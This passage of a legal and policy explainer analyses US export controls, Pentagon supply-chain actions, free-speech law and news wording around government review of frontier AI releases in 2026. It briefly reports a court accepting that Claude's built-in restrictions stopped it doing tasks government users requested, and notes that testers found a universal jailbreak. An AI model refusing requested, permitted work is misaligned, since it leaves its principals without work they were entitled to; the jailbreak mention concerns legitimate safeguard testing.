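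Hoefer points out that the letter left a policy choice open. The government could restrict only models that add to what an adversary can already do, or it could restrict any model with a dangerous ability. Anthropic's complaint that weaker models found the same software flaws is a good objection under the first approach but nearly irrelevant under the second. The second approach is easier to administer, though it would cover many more models.

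### Foreign nationals inside the United States

Under the *deemed export* rule in US export law, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, even in conversation, counts as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a company shows controlled source code to a Canadian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco, it has exported the code to Canada. An engineer with a green card doesn't count as a foreign person.

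The export-control rule applies most clearly to Anthropic's own staff. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls the model's weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself. An employee who works directly with the weights has access to everything needed to run the model elsewhere. But Rozenshtein warns that a ban on foreign employees could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw that worried the government.

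### Is using a hosted model an export?

The legality of the June directive depends largely on whether Anthropic "releases" the model when an ordinary customer uses it. The customer sends a question and gets an answer back, but never receives the weights.

Past practice suggests that remote access alone isn't an export. Mayer Brown cites BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export, as long as the customer received no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on the bureau's website when the directive went out. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled technology. Members would have had little reason to pass it if they thought BIS already had that power, though a court might give limited weight to a bill that hasn't become law.

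The regulations support the same conclusion. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS wrote in 2016 that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to a technology isn't one either. The deemed-export rule also excludes *object code*, the form of a program that a computer runs and people can't easily read. BIS doesn't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a release, even though specialists can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

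The government's best reply is based on *distillation*, which means training one model on another's answers to huge numbers of questions. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough answers let a rival copy much of the model's ability, officials can argue that access gradually gives away the technology. The object-code exclusion is a strong objection to this argument, since reverse engineering also slowly extracts what the owner didn't hand over.

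Rozenshtein also suggests that some of the models' answers are controlled technology. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, which could cover instructions for a cyberattack. Under this theory nobody has to decide whether the model was released, because the user plainly receives the answer. The theory would justify controls on dangerous answers much better than it would justify banning a French student from asking for help with an essay. Lutnick also directed his letter at the two models and didn't mention particular outputs.

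Based on the published material, the directive looks defensible as applied to employees with access to the weights, but doubtful as applied to customers. The government could strengthen its position by adding frontier models to the control list, where every developer could see the threshold. Mayer Brown suggests doing this through a holding category known as 0Y521. The Biden administration put model weights on the list in January 2025, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

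Emergency sanctions law looks no more promising. The Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud services to Russia, but Congress has barred sanctions on "informational materials", and a model's answers may qualify.

Export rules exempt software that its owner has already made widely available. This exemption fits an open-weight model, which anyone can download, better than one on Anthropic's servers. BIS might have some power to stop a developer from publishing weights abroad, but it would have little once the weights were public.

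### How little a court can review

A company that thinks an agency has misread the law can usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges strike down decisions that are arbitrary or badly explained. The Export Control Reform Act exempts export-control decisions from those provisions, but a challenger can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded the powers Congress gave them. Courts heard both kinds of claim under an older export law with a similar exemption.

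The exemption matters a great deal in a case like Anthropic's. Evidence that weaker models could write the same exploit code would help show that the directive was arbitrary, but the exemption is meant to block that argument. The evidence would be less useful for showing that BIS had no power over remote access.

Anthropic did not sue over the directive, but its customer Legion LegalTech sued the US government on 23 June. Legion, an American company with staff in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. It claims that the directive went beyond export law, emergency sanctions law and the Administrative Procedure Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential" in its complaint, as quoted in The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5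 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, so a judge had little left to undo. Courts normally dismiss a dispute that is over, although they sometimes make an exception for short government actions that are likely to happen again.

HSF Kramer concludes that negotiating may get a company faster results than litigation. That is sensible advice for a company losing sales every day, but it means judges may never decide whether the government's theory is right. Negotiation can also add obligations that no statute requires. For example, in a letter of 26 June easing the controls on Mythos 5, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had "committed to work with the US government on protocols and standards and releases".

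### The government as a customer

As a customer, the government can require testing, security measures or broad rights of use in its contracts. NSPM-11, a national security memorandum from June 2026, directs agencies to ensure, through contracts "or other means", that no company can disable or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. A contract clause written for this purpose could require the government's consent for updates to the military's version but not the public one.

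The Pentagon went further with Anthropic by labelling it a *supply chain risk*, a ground for excluding a supplier from government systems. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms barring the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In March the department ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

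The department relied on two statutes, so Anthropic fought two cases, with opposite results. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism and denied it a fair process. She found that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). Lin permanently blocked the designation at issue in that case but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means, as MeriTalk reported.

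A month later a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, by two votes to one. That law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that someone may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product to disrupt it or spy through it. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. It also noted a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude's use in an ongoing military operation. In the majority's view, the department acted because the company had refused a contract term, and the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech didn't prevent the department from doing so.

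On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In November, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings for the executive.

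Neither statute lets the Pentagon stop a public release. But a developer that officials have asked to delay a model could still worry about the Washington ruling. If a court treats refusing a government demand as a business decision rather than speech, a company that suffers for refusing will find it harder to prove retaliation.

### Is releasing a model speech?

For free-speech purposes, a language model has something in common with both an aircraft and a book, since it is a machine that produces text. A law requiring approval for new aircraft raises no free-speech problem, because an aircraft isn't speech, but one requiring approval for new books would almost certainly be unconstitutional.

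The nearest precedents come from disputes over encryption in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written called Snuffle, but the government treated the code as a weapon that needed an export licence. A federal appeals panel sided with Bernstein in 1999 because programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, and it found the licensing system to be an unlawful restraint on that communication. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so the ruling is not binding precedent.

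Other courts agreed that code can be speech but gave the government more room to regulate it. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code but that judges should also consider what the code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The program communicated to people who could read it, but the order targeted its ability to unlock films.

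Mark and Scher argue that weights fall on the unprotected side of this line. In their view, engineers write and discuss training algorithms, but nobody discusses a model's billions of numbers one by one or uses them to express an idea to another person. They compare weights to object code, which instructs a machine, and a model to a skyscraper, whose appearance may be expressive but whose lift shafts and fire exits the city can still regulate.

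The comparison with a lift shaft is weakest when it comes to what a model is for, because people use models to write. Mark and Scher themselves think the First Amendment probably protects text that a person creates with a model. The amendment also protects people's right to receive information, which may cover a model's answers even if the model has no rights of its own. According to a post about a stalking case on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a court order forcing OpenAI to cut off a user would raise a First Amendment question, although OpenAI could choose to cut off the same user. A government order to withhold a model from everyone might raise the same question for millions of users.

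### Prior restraint and the film censor's rules

A *prior restraint* stops speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. To block a publication, the government must generally show that the publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Very few dangers meet that standard, and a prediction that a model might help an unknown attacker probably wouldn't.

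Licensing systems sometimes survive under a different test. In 1962 Ronald Freedman showed the film *Revenge at Daybreak* at a Baltimore cinema without first submitting it to Maryland's censors. The state admitted that it would have licensed the film, but prosecuted Freedman for not asking. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) and set out what a censorship system needs:

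1. The censor may hold up a film only briefly before a court can consider it.
2. The court must decide promptly.
3. The censor must go to court to stop the film, and must prove that the law doesn't protect it.

The June directive had none of these safeguards. It applied "until further notice", gave no deadline for a decision, and rested on a statute that keeps most complaints out of court. The 1999 panel objected to similar gaps in the encryption rules. *Freedman* applies only if offering a hosted model is protected speech, but if a court held that it is, the directive would be very hard to defend.

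A carefully written approval law has a much better chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge. It could require officials to test whether a model can break into computer networks or help make a biological weapon, and forbid them to consider the political content of its answers. The government could then argue, as in *Corley*, that it is regulating what the software does. Mark and Scher expect approval to survive even if models count as speech, because the law could supply the procedural safeguards. They see administrative law as a bigger obstacle, because agencies may write rules too slowly to keep up with the technology.

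A law that met *Freedman* in full, for example by giving officials 30 days and then requiring them to persuade a judge, would look more like merger control than drug approval. Courts have relaxed the third requirement for some business licences, and in 2002 the Supreme Court held that a permit system that doesn't depend on the content of speech need not meet the *Freedman* rules, provided officials follow clear standards and courts can review their decisions. A law focused on hacking ability might qualify, but one that limited what a chatbot may say probably wouldn't.

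The safeguards around a model make that distinction harder to draw. Fable 5 returned in July with a new classifier that blocks some requests. speechmap's *Algorithmic Prior Restraint* calls this the first speech boundary in a frontier model that a government negotiated, and quotes Lutnick's statement that Commerce had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve" the model. A filter against exploit code does limit what users can read. But Anthropic describes it as a security measure it trained itself, and blocking working attack code is very different from suppressing an opinion. The complaint about the filter's false alarms is stronger, since they also block lawful answers.

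### When a request becomes coercion

Officials may ask a company for almost anything and argue hard for it, but they violate the First Amendment if they use threats to suppress speech that they couldn't lawfully ban.

The Supreme Court drew this line in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unfit for young people, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited to ask what the distributors had done in response. The commission could not ban a book or punish anyone itself, but the Court found that its notices worked as censorship. Reason's *The Supreme Court Ruled Against 'Informal Censorship' 6 Decades Ago* (2026) says a suggestion crosses the line when it is "tantamount" to a command.

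*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) involved a regulator with real power. The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, accused New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, of pressing insurers to stop doing business with it. It alleged that she had offered one insurer leniency for unrelated violations in return. The Court held unanimously that the alleged conduct would be unlawful coercion, but did not decide whether it had occurred.

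Courts ask whether a reasonable person would take the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Judges look at the official's words and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company felt threatened, and whether anyone mentioned consequences. Lakier (2026), in *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning*, writes that lower courts have long disagreed about what counts as informal censorship and argues that *Vullo* should end the disagreement.

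If officials ask a developer to delay a model for 30 days, they can easily show their power over the company, because Commerce has already used an export letter against a competitor and the Pentagon has used a supply-chain designation. At the House hearing in July, a congressman questioned whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread, and that developers considering bypassing the June order's process now knew this.

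That statement comes close to tying a voluntary programme to a penalty for staying out. The government could reply that Kessler was describing its lawful powers, and that officials may warn a company about a law they honestly intend to enforce. This reply would be much stronger if a court had confirmed that export law covers hosted models, because a threat to use a power the government doesn't have looks more like the pressure in *Bantam Books*.

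The GPT-5.6 request would be harder to challenge. A challenger could point out that it came 13 days after the directive to Anthropic, and that OpenAI publicly objected to the process while complying with it. But Kessler had not yet testified, no public account describes an official threatening OpenAI, and the company called its cooperation voluntary.

### What a challenger would have to prove

To rely on *Bantam Books* and *Vullo*, a developer would first have to show that the officials were targeting speech. This would be easy if they had demanded that a chatbot stop criticising the president. In Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, two First Amendment experts say that *Vullo* gives AI companies a strong legal position in that situation. Targeting of speech would be difficult to show if the officials wanted time to patch government computers before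 a powerful hacking tool went on sale. Even a clear threat might then fall outside these two cases, and the developer would have to argue instead that the officials had exceeded their statutory powers.

The developer would also need evidence of the threat and of its effect. Internal messages would provide both if they showed that the developer had planned to launch on Thursday and stopped after an official mentioned export controls. A record of friendly meetings and shared concerns would help the government.

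To prove retaliation, a company has to show that officials punished it for something it said. Anthropic persuaded Judge Lin partly because officials had been open about their anger. In a challenge to the export directive, it could point to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who welcomed the controls and celebrated having "kicked [Anthropic] out of our building". It could add that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. But Hegseth didn't sign the export letter, and Commerce could answer that it would have acted on the Amazon research no matter who had built the model.

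Customers may also find it hard to show that the government caused a delay. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a case from social media users who said that federal officials had pressured platforms into removing their posts. The users couldn't show that the government, rather than the platforms' own policies, had probably caused the removals. A hospital that wanted GPT-5.6 in June could at least point to OpenAI's statement that it was limiting the preview at the government's request. If a developer delays a model without giving a reason, its customers may have no way to show that the government was involved.

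## Describing a programme accurately

A customer who wants to know whether officials delayed a model's release often has only a launch post or a news story. In July 2026 Axios, relying on one unnamed source, reported that the Trump administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch of GPT-5.6. Reuters' summary of that report, *OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout, Axios reports* (2026), described a launch that the Commerce Department "has approved", though Reuters added that it couldn't immediately verify the story. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* called it permission. The website AlgeriaTech then wrote that OpenAI had confirmed that CAISI "cleared" the rollout through a "formal US government review gate".

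The last version has CAISI, a testing centre that can't block a release, deciding on one. It also says the gate operated under a framework established on 2 June, but the order of that date only told agencies to design a framework, and they had until August. This would have been more accurate:

> OpenAI will release GPT-5.6 to the public on Thursday, after a delay that US officials requested. The company says the government has agreed to the release, though no law required it to wait for that agreement.

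### What each word claims

| Word | Facts it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tested | A named body ran tests on a known version of the model, for known dangers. | What the testers found and whether anyone acted on it |
| Reviewed | Somebody examined the model or documents about it. | Whether they ran tests, and who decided what to do next |
| Vetted | Somebody checked a model, customer or employee for reasons to reject it. | Whether the checker could reject anything |
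| Cleared | A named authority finished a check without objecting, or lifted a restriction. | Whether release had to wait for this |
| Given the green light | An official told the developer to go ahead. | Whether the developer needed to hear it |
| Approved | Somebody with the power to refuse said yes to a particular thing. | Whether that thing was the release, a list of customers or a new safeguard |
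| Certified | A body issued a document confirming that the model or company meets a named standard. | Whether selling without the document is lawful |
| Licensed | A law forbids some act without permission, and an authority gave permission. | Which act, and whether the licence covers the company or one model |

The passive voice lets writers use any of these words without saying who acted, as in "GPT-5.6 was cleared." Writers can check such a sentence by making the official its subject. If they can't say who cleared the model, they don't know enough to use the word.

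People often lack the evidence to say that a government "tested" a model. For example, according to Forlini, Google said in July that it had given officials access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. That is enough to say that Google gave the government early access, but not that officials tested the model. They might only have used it to search their own software for flaws, or barely opened it.

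"Approved" may accurately describe one part of a programme but not another. Axios reported in June that officials wanted GPT-5.6 to go only to "government-approved partners" at first. If officials could remove a company from OpenAI's list, they approved the partners, but that wouldn't mean they approved the public launch.

The word "licensed" can also mislead, because open-weight models usually come with a licence from the developer. That licence sets the developer's terms for people who download the weights and has nothing to do with a regulator.

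### Why "vetting" and "review" hide who decides

"Vet" and "review" both describe an examination, and readers have to guess whether the examiner also makes the decision. An employer who vets a job applicant can turn the applicant down, but a critic who reviews a film can't keep it out of cinemas.

*Trump Eyes Federal Reviews for Advanced AI Models Before Launch* (Ticong, 2026) describes a plan that might not have let the government stop a launch. The article explains this clearly, but someone who read only the headline could easily think the government would be able to veto a launch.

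The San Mateo Daily Journal ran the same Associated Press story under two headlines, *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* and *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*. The second is better because "invites" implies that developers can decline. It still leaves out who decides on the release, which needs another sentence: "Officials may examine the model, but the developer decides when to release it."

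### Thirty days before what?

Executive Order 14409 lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and those partners may have it for months before the public does. Many reports left out the partners. In the Associated Press article *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*, O'Brien (2026) wrote that officials could vet models for up to a month "before their public release". Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) also describes the period as ending at public release.

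Other versions changed more. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) turns a maximum into a fixed period by saying access takes place "30 days before they plan to release the models to the public". University of Georgia's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, a reposted news story, says the order "gives" the government access, although only a developer can do that. Forlini took the 30 days to be how long companies have to submit a model.

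Lawyers made the same mistake. Taft opened its bulletin with a review before public release and gave the correct rule further down, so a journalist who quoted only the first paragraph would have repeated the error. This version is about as short as the wrong ones:

> Developers may give the government access to AI models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before other chosen partners get them. Taking part is voluntary.

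The Tom's Hardware news story *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* describes the programme accurately. It describes access "before any wider release" and explains that the government gets it before other trusted partners do.

The word "pending" can wrongly suggest that a model's release depends on how a review turns out. According to Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026), the government would get models up to 30 days before their broader release, "pending the federal review". Deleting the quoted phrase would fix the sentence.

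### Does the order prohibit licensing?

Carahsoft, which sells technology to government agencies, claims in its summary *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* that the order "explicitly prohibits" any new mandatory licensing requirement for AI models. The Washington Examiner also wrote "prohibited". *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, goes further, saying the order "slams the door" on an FDA for AI.

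Section 3(c) only prevents officials from treating section 3 as authority for a licensing system. It does not prevent the government from creating one under other legal authority. The clause gave up very little because, as Just Security points out, the order invokes no statute that could have supported mandatory licensing. The NYU article itself points out that a mandatory system would need the order's classified benchmark, which suggests that such a system is still possible.

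> Nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, but Congress could still require it by law.

On the largest question, WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* is right: the order doesn't make release depend on government approval. But the law firm describes the order's clearinghouse as dealing with security flaws "in unreleased AI models" and calls the trusted partners "government-selected". The clearinghouse covers flaws in software generally, and under the order developers and the government choose the partners together. A developer misled by the first mistake might prepare to report weaknesses in its own unfinished models. A corrected sentence would read:

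> The order creates a voluntary clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws, and developers may work with the government to choose trusted partners.

Later reports suggest officials may have had more say over partners than this. A client alert about the order's text should still describe the text and cover those reports in a separate paragraph.

### The May 2026 testing agreements

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models, which PYMNTS reported under the headline *Google, Microsoft, xAI Agree to US Government Oversight of New AI Models* (2026). "Oversight" usually means that someone can give instructions or impose consequences, but NIST announced no such powers.

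SiliconANGLE's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to allow government safety checks* (2026) says the companies will share models "to ensure the technologies do not pose a threat". Testers can look for threats, but they can't ensure that there are none, and CAISI couldn't make a company remove one. Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) says the arrangement gives the government "influence and review", which could mean anything from informal contact to a veto, though its next sentence adds that officials are not blocking releases.

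Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), a policy database entry, classifies the agreements as a "Testing requirement". This label may be more harmful than an imprecise headline, because a researcher counting such entries would count three voluntary agreements as rules.

The opposite error appears in The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*, which says that the arrangement "has no legal basis". If this means that no statute compels the companies to take part, it is correct. But it could also suggest that the testing is improper, and a company is free to let a government agency examine its product. All of these reports could have used something like this:

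> Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let a Commerce Department centre test their AI models before and after release. The centre can't block a release.

### A developer's own account

OpenAI wrote in its GPT-5.6 launch post that it had "previewed our plans and the models' capabilities" to the US government, which could mean anything from a slide presentation to a month of hands-on testing. It also called its first customers "trusted partners", the term used in the June order. But the framework for choosing partners under that order was unfinished, so the term is not evidence that these companies had been through its selection process.

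The post also says that GPT-5.6 doesn't cross the "Cyber Critical" threshold. OpenAI set that threshold itself, and it is separate from the classified threshold that determines whether the order covers a model. The post describes extensive testing by OpenAI, including more than 700,000 hours of computing time spent on automated attempts to get past the safeguards, but it gives no result from a government test.

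A clearer account would keep these facts apart:

> We showed US officials GPT-5.6 before launch. They asked us to start with a small group of customers, and we told them who those customers were. In our own tests, the model stayed below the highest level of cyber risk in our safety framework. We are not reporting any government test results here.

If officials could reject a customer, the company should say that too. A developer that has results from government testing can say which body tested the model, which version it received, how long it had for testing, and what, if anything, the developer changed afterwards.

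### Who prefers which words

Governments have good reasons to avoid the word "licensing". A licensing system would need a legal basis and invite lawsuits, and the word conflicts with a promise to cut regulation. O'Brien reported that on the day Trump signed the June order, the White House posted, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models". This denial is narrow, because it would still be true if officials oversaw only the ten most capable models.

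Officials are less careful with their wording when they can take credit. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used "approve" when celebrating the return of Fable 5, a few days before the White House insisted that it doesn't grant permission for releases. It helps to check whether an official is announcing a success or answering a complaint.

Developers benefit when testing sounds like endorsement. Anthropic listed "Deeper government collaboration" in its post about the return of Fable 5, which the same government had forced offline. An earlier Anthropic post, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, calls the testers' outside perspective "invaluable". A buyer would learn nothing from that praise alone, but the post also discloses that the testers produced an effective universal jailbreak, so readers can see that the safeguards failed and that the company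 was working on them.

A developer that dislikes a process may stress the pressure instead. OpenAI did this when it objected to the limits on GPT-5.6 in the post that announced them.

Critics tend to describe a programme with the strongest term available. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) repeats an argument from earlier in June that the order was really creating "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", and says that the action against Fable 5 and the limits on GPT-5.6 proved this correct. Those events are evidence of pressure on developers but weak evidence about the order, because the government used export law for Fable 5 and a request for GPT-5.6, and the order's framework didn't exist yet.

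Conner (2026) uses the phrase "De Facto AI Model Licensing System" in the title of *The Many Open Questions* as though the label were settled, but he lists which models the framework covers as an open question. He may still be right, since two companies did have to satisfy officials that summer. A journalist can attribute the label to him and then describe what officials did.

Critics who want stronger rules sometimes understate what a voluntary programme can do. After Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex wrote that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. He is right that the institute cannot compel a company to cooperate, but his description understates its ability to find problems when companies do.

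### A short form for any programme

Six facts are enough to describe most programmes in a news story, a contract or a briefing. The table lists them for CAISI's May 2026 agreements and for China's rules on public chatbots, which function as an approval requirement.

| | CAISI testing agreements | China's filing rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the model? | CAISI, sometimes with evaluators from other agencies | Provincial internet regulators, who test it and pass the file to the national regulator |
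| When? | Before and after release. NIST gave no fixed period. | In practice, before a public launch in mainland China |
| For what purpose? | To measure capabilities and national security risks, and for research | To check the service's security, mostly what the model may say |
| Under what authority? | Agreements that the companies signed voluntarily | Article 17 of the 2023 Interim Measures |
| What may the government do with the result? | Inform agencies and suggest improvements to the developer | Issue or withhold a filing number |
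| What happens if the developer declines? | It can still release the model. NIST mentioned no penalty. | It can't lawfully offer a service that the filing rule covers, but research and internal use remain open. |

The first column makes a usable paragraph almost as it stands:

> CAISI tests models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for national security risks, before and after release, under voluntary agreements. It can recommend changes, but a company that declines testing can still release its model.

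The second needs a sentence about practice as well as law:

Companies offering public chatbots in mainland China must assess them and file with the internet regulator. The rules call this filing, but in practice companies wait for a filing number before they launch, and officials can withhold it.

Writers most often leave out what happens if the developer declines, perhaps because so few developers do. When a developer has declined, the case is worth describing. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without giving it to UK AISI, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Readers learn more about the British programme from the fact that the launch went ahead than from the word "voluntary", but they learn little about the American one, because the White House says it wanted American testing to come first.

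Buyers can use the same form and ask which body tested which version, for what, and whether they can see the result. These questions are better than the one AlgeriaTech advises companies to ask, which is whether a model "cleared" government review, because a salesperson can answer yes to that without giving any details. If the answer is that the government has seen the model but the results are confidential, the buyer has learned only that the government had access and should rely on other tests.

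### When the terms are secret

The framework under the June order was still unpublished when CBS News wrote about it on 10 September. A writer can describe it anyway by keeping published text, attributed reports and inference in separate sentences:

Under the June order, developers may give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. People briefed on the unpublished framework told Axios that it covers only closed models. If that is right, a model with published weights would fall outside the programme, regardless of its hacking capability.

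Anyone can check the first sentence against the White House order. The second relies on unnamed people and includes their description. The third is the writer's own reasoning, and "if that is right" marks the assumption it depends on.

Attribution should go back to the original source. Reuters' October story about moving CAISSI officials to the White House relayed a report by The Information, which relied on a White House official and a senior Commerce Department official. Writing that "Reuters confirmed the move" would be wrong. The story would still rest on those two officials even if 20 other outlets repeated it.

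On 4 August, Forlini wrote that it was unclear whether the framework was final, while the CBS News headline *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* attributes to an official the claim that it was. Anyone citing either story should give its date and say who made the claim.

A description should make clear when information is missing. The White House has not released the framework document, so people outside the programme can say only that no published text mentions a penalty for a developer that launches early, not that the framework contains none. They can correct that statement if the document is released.
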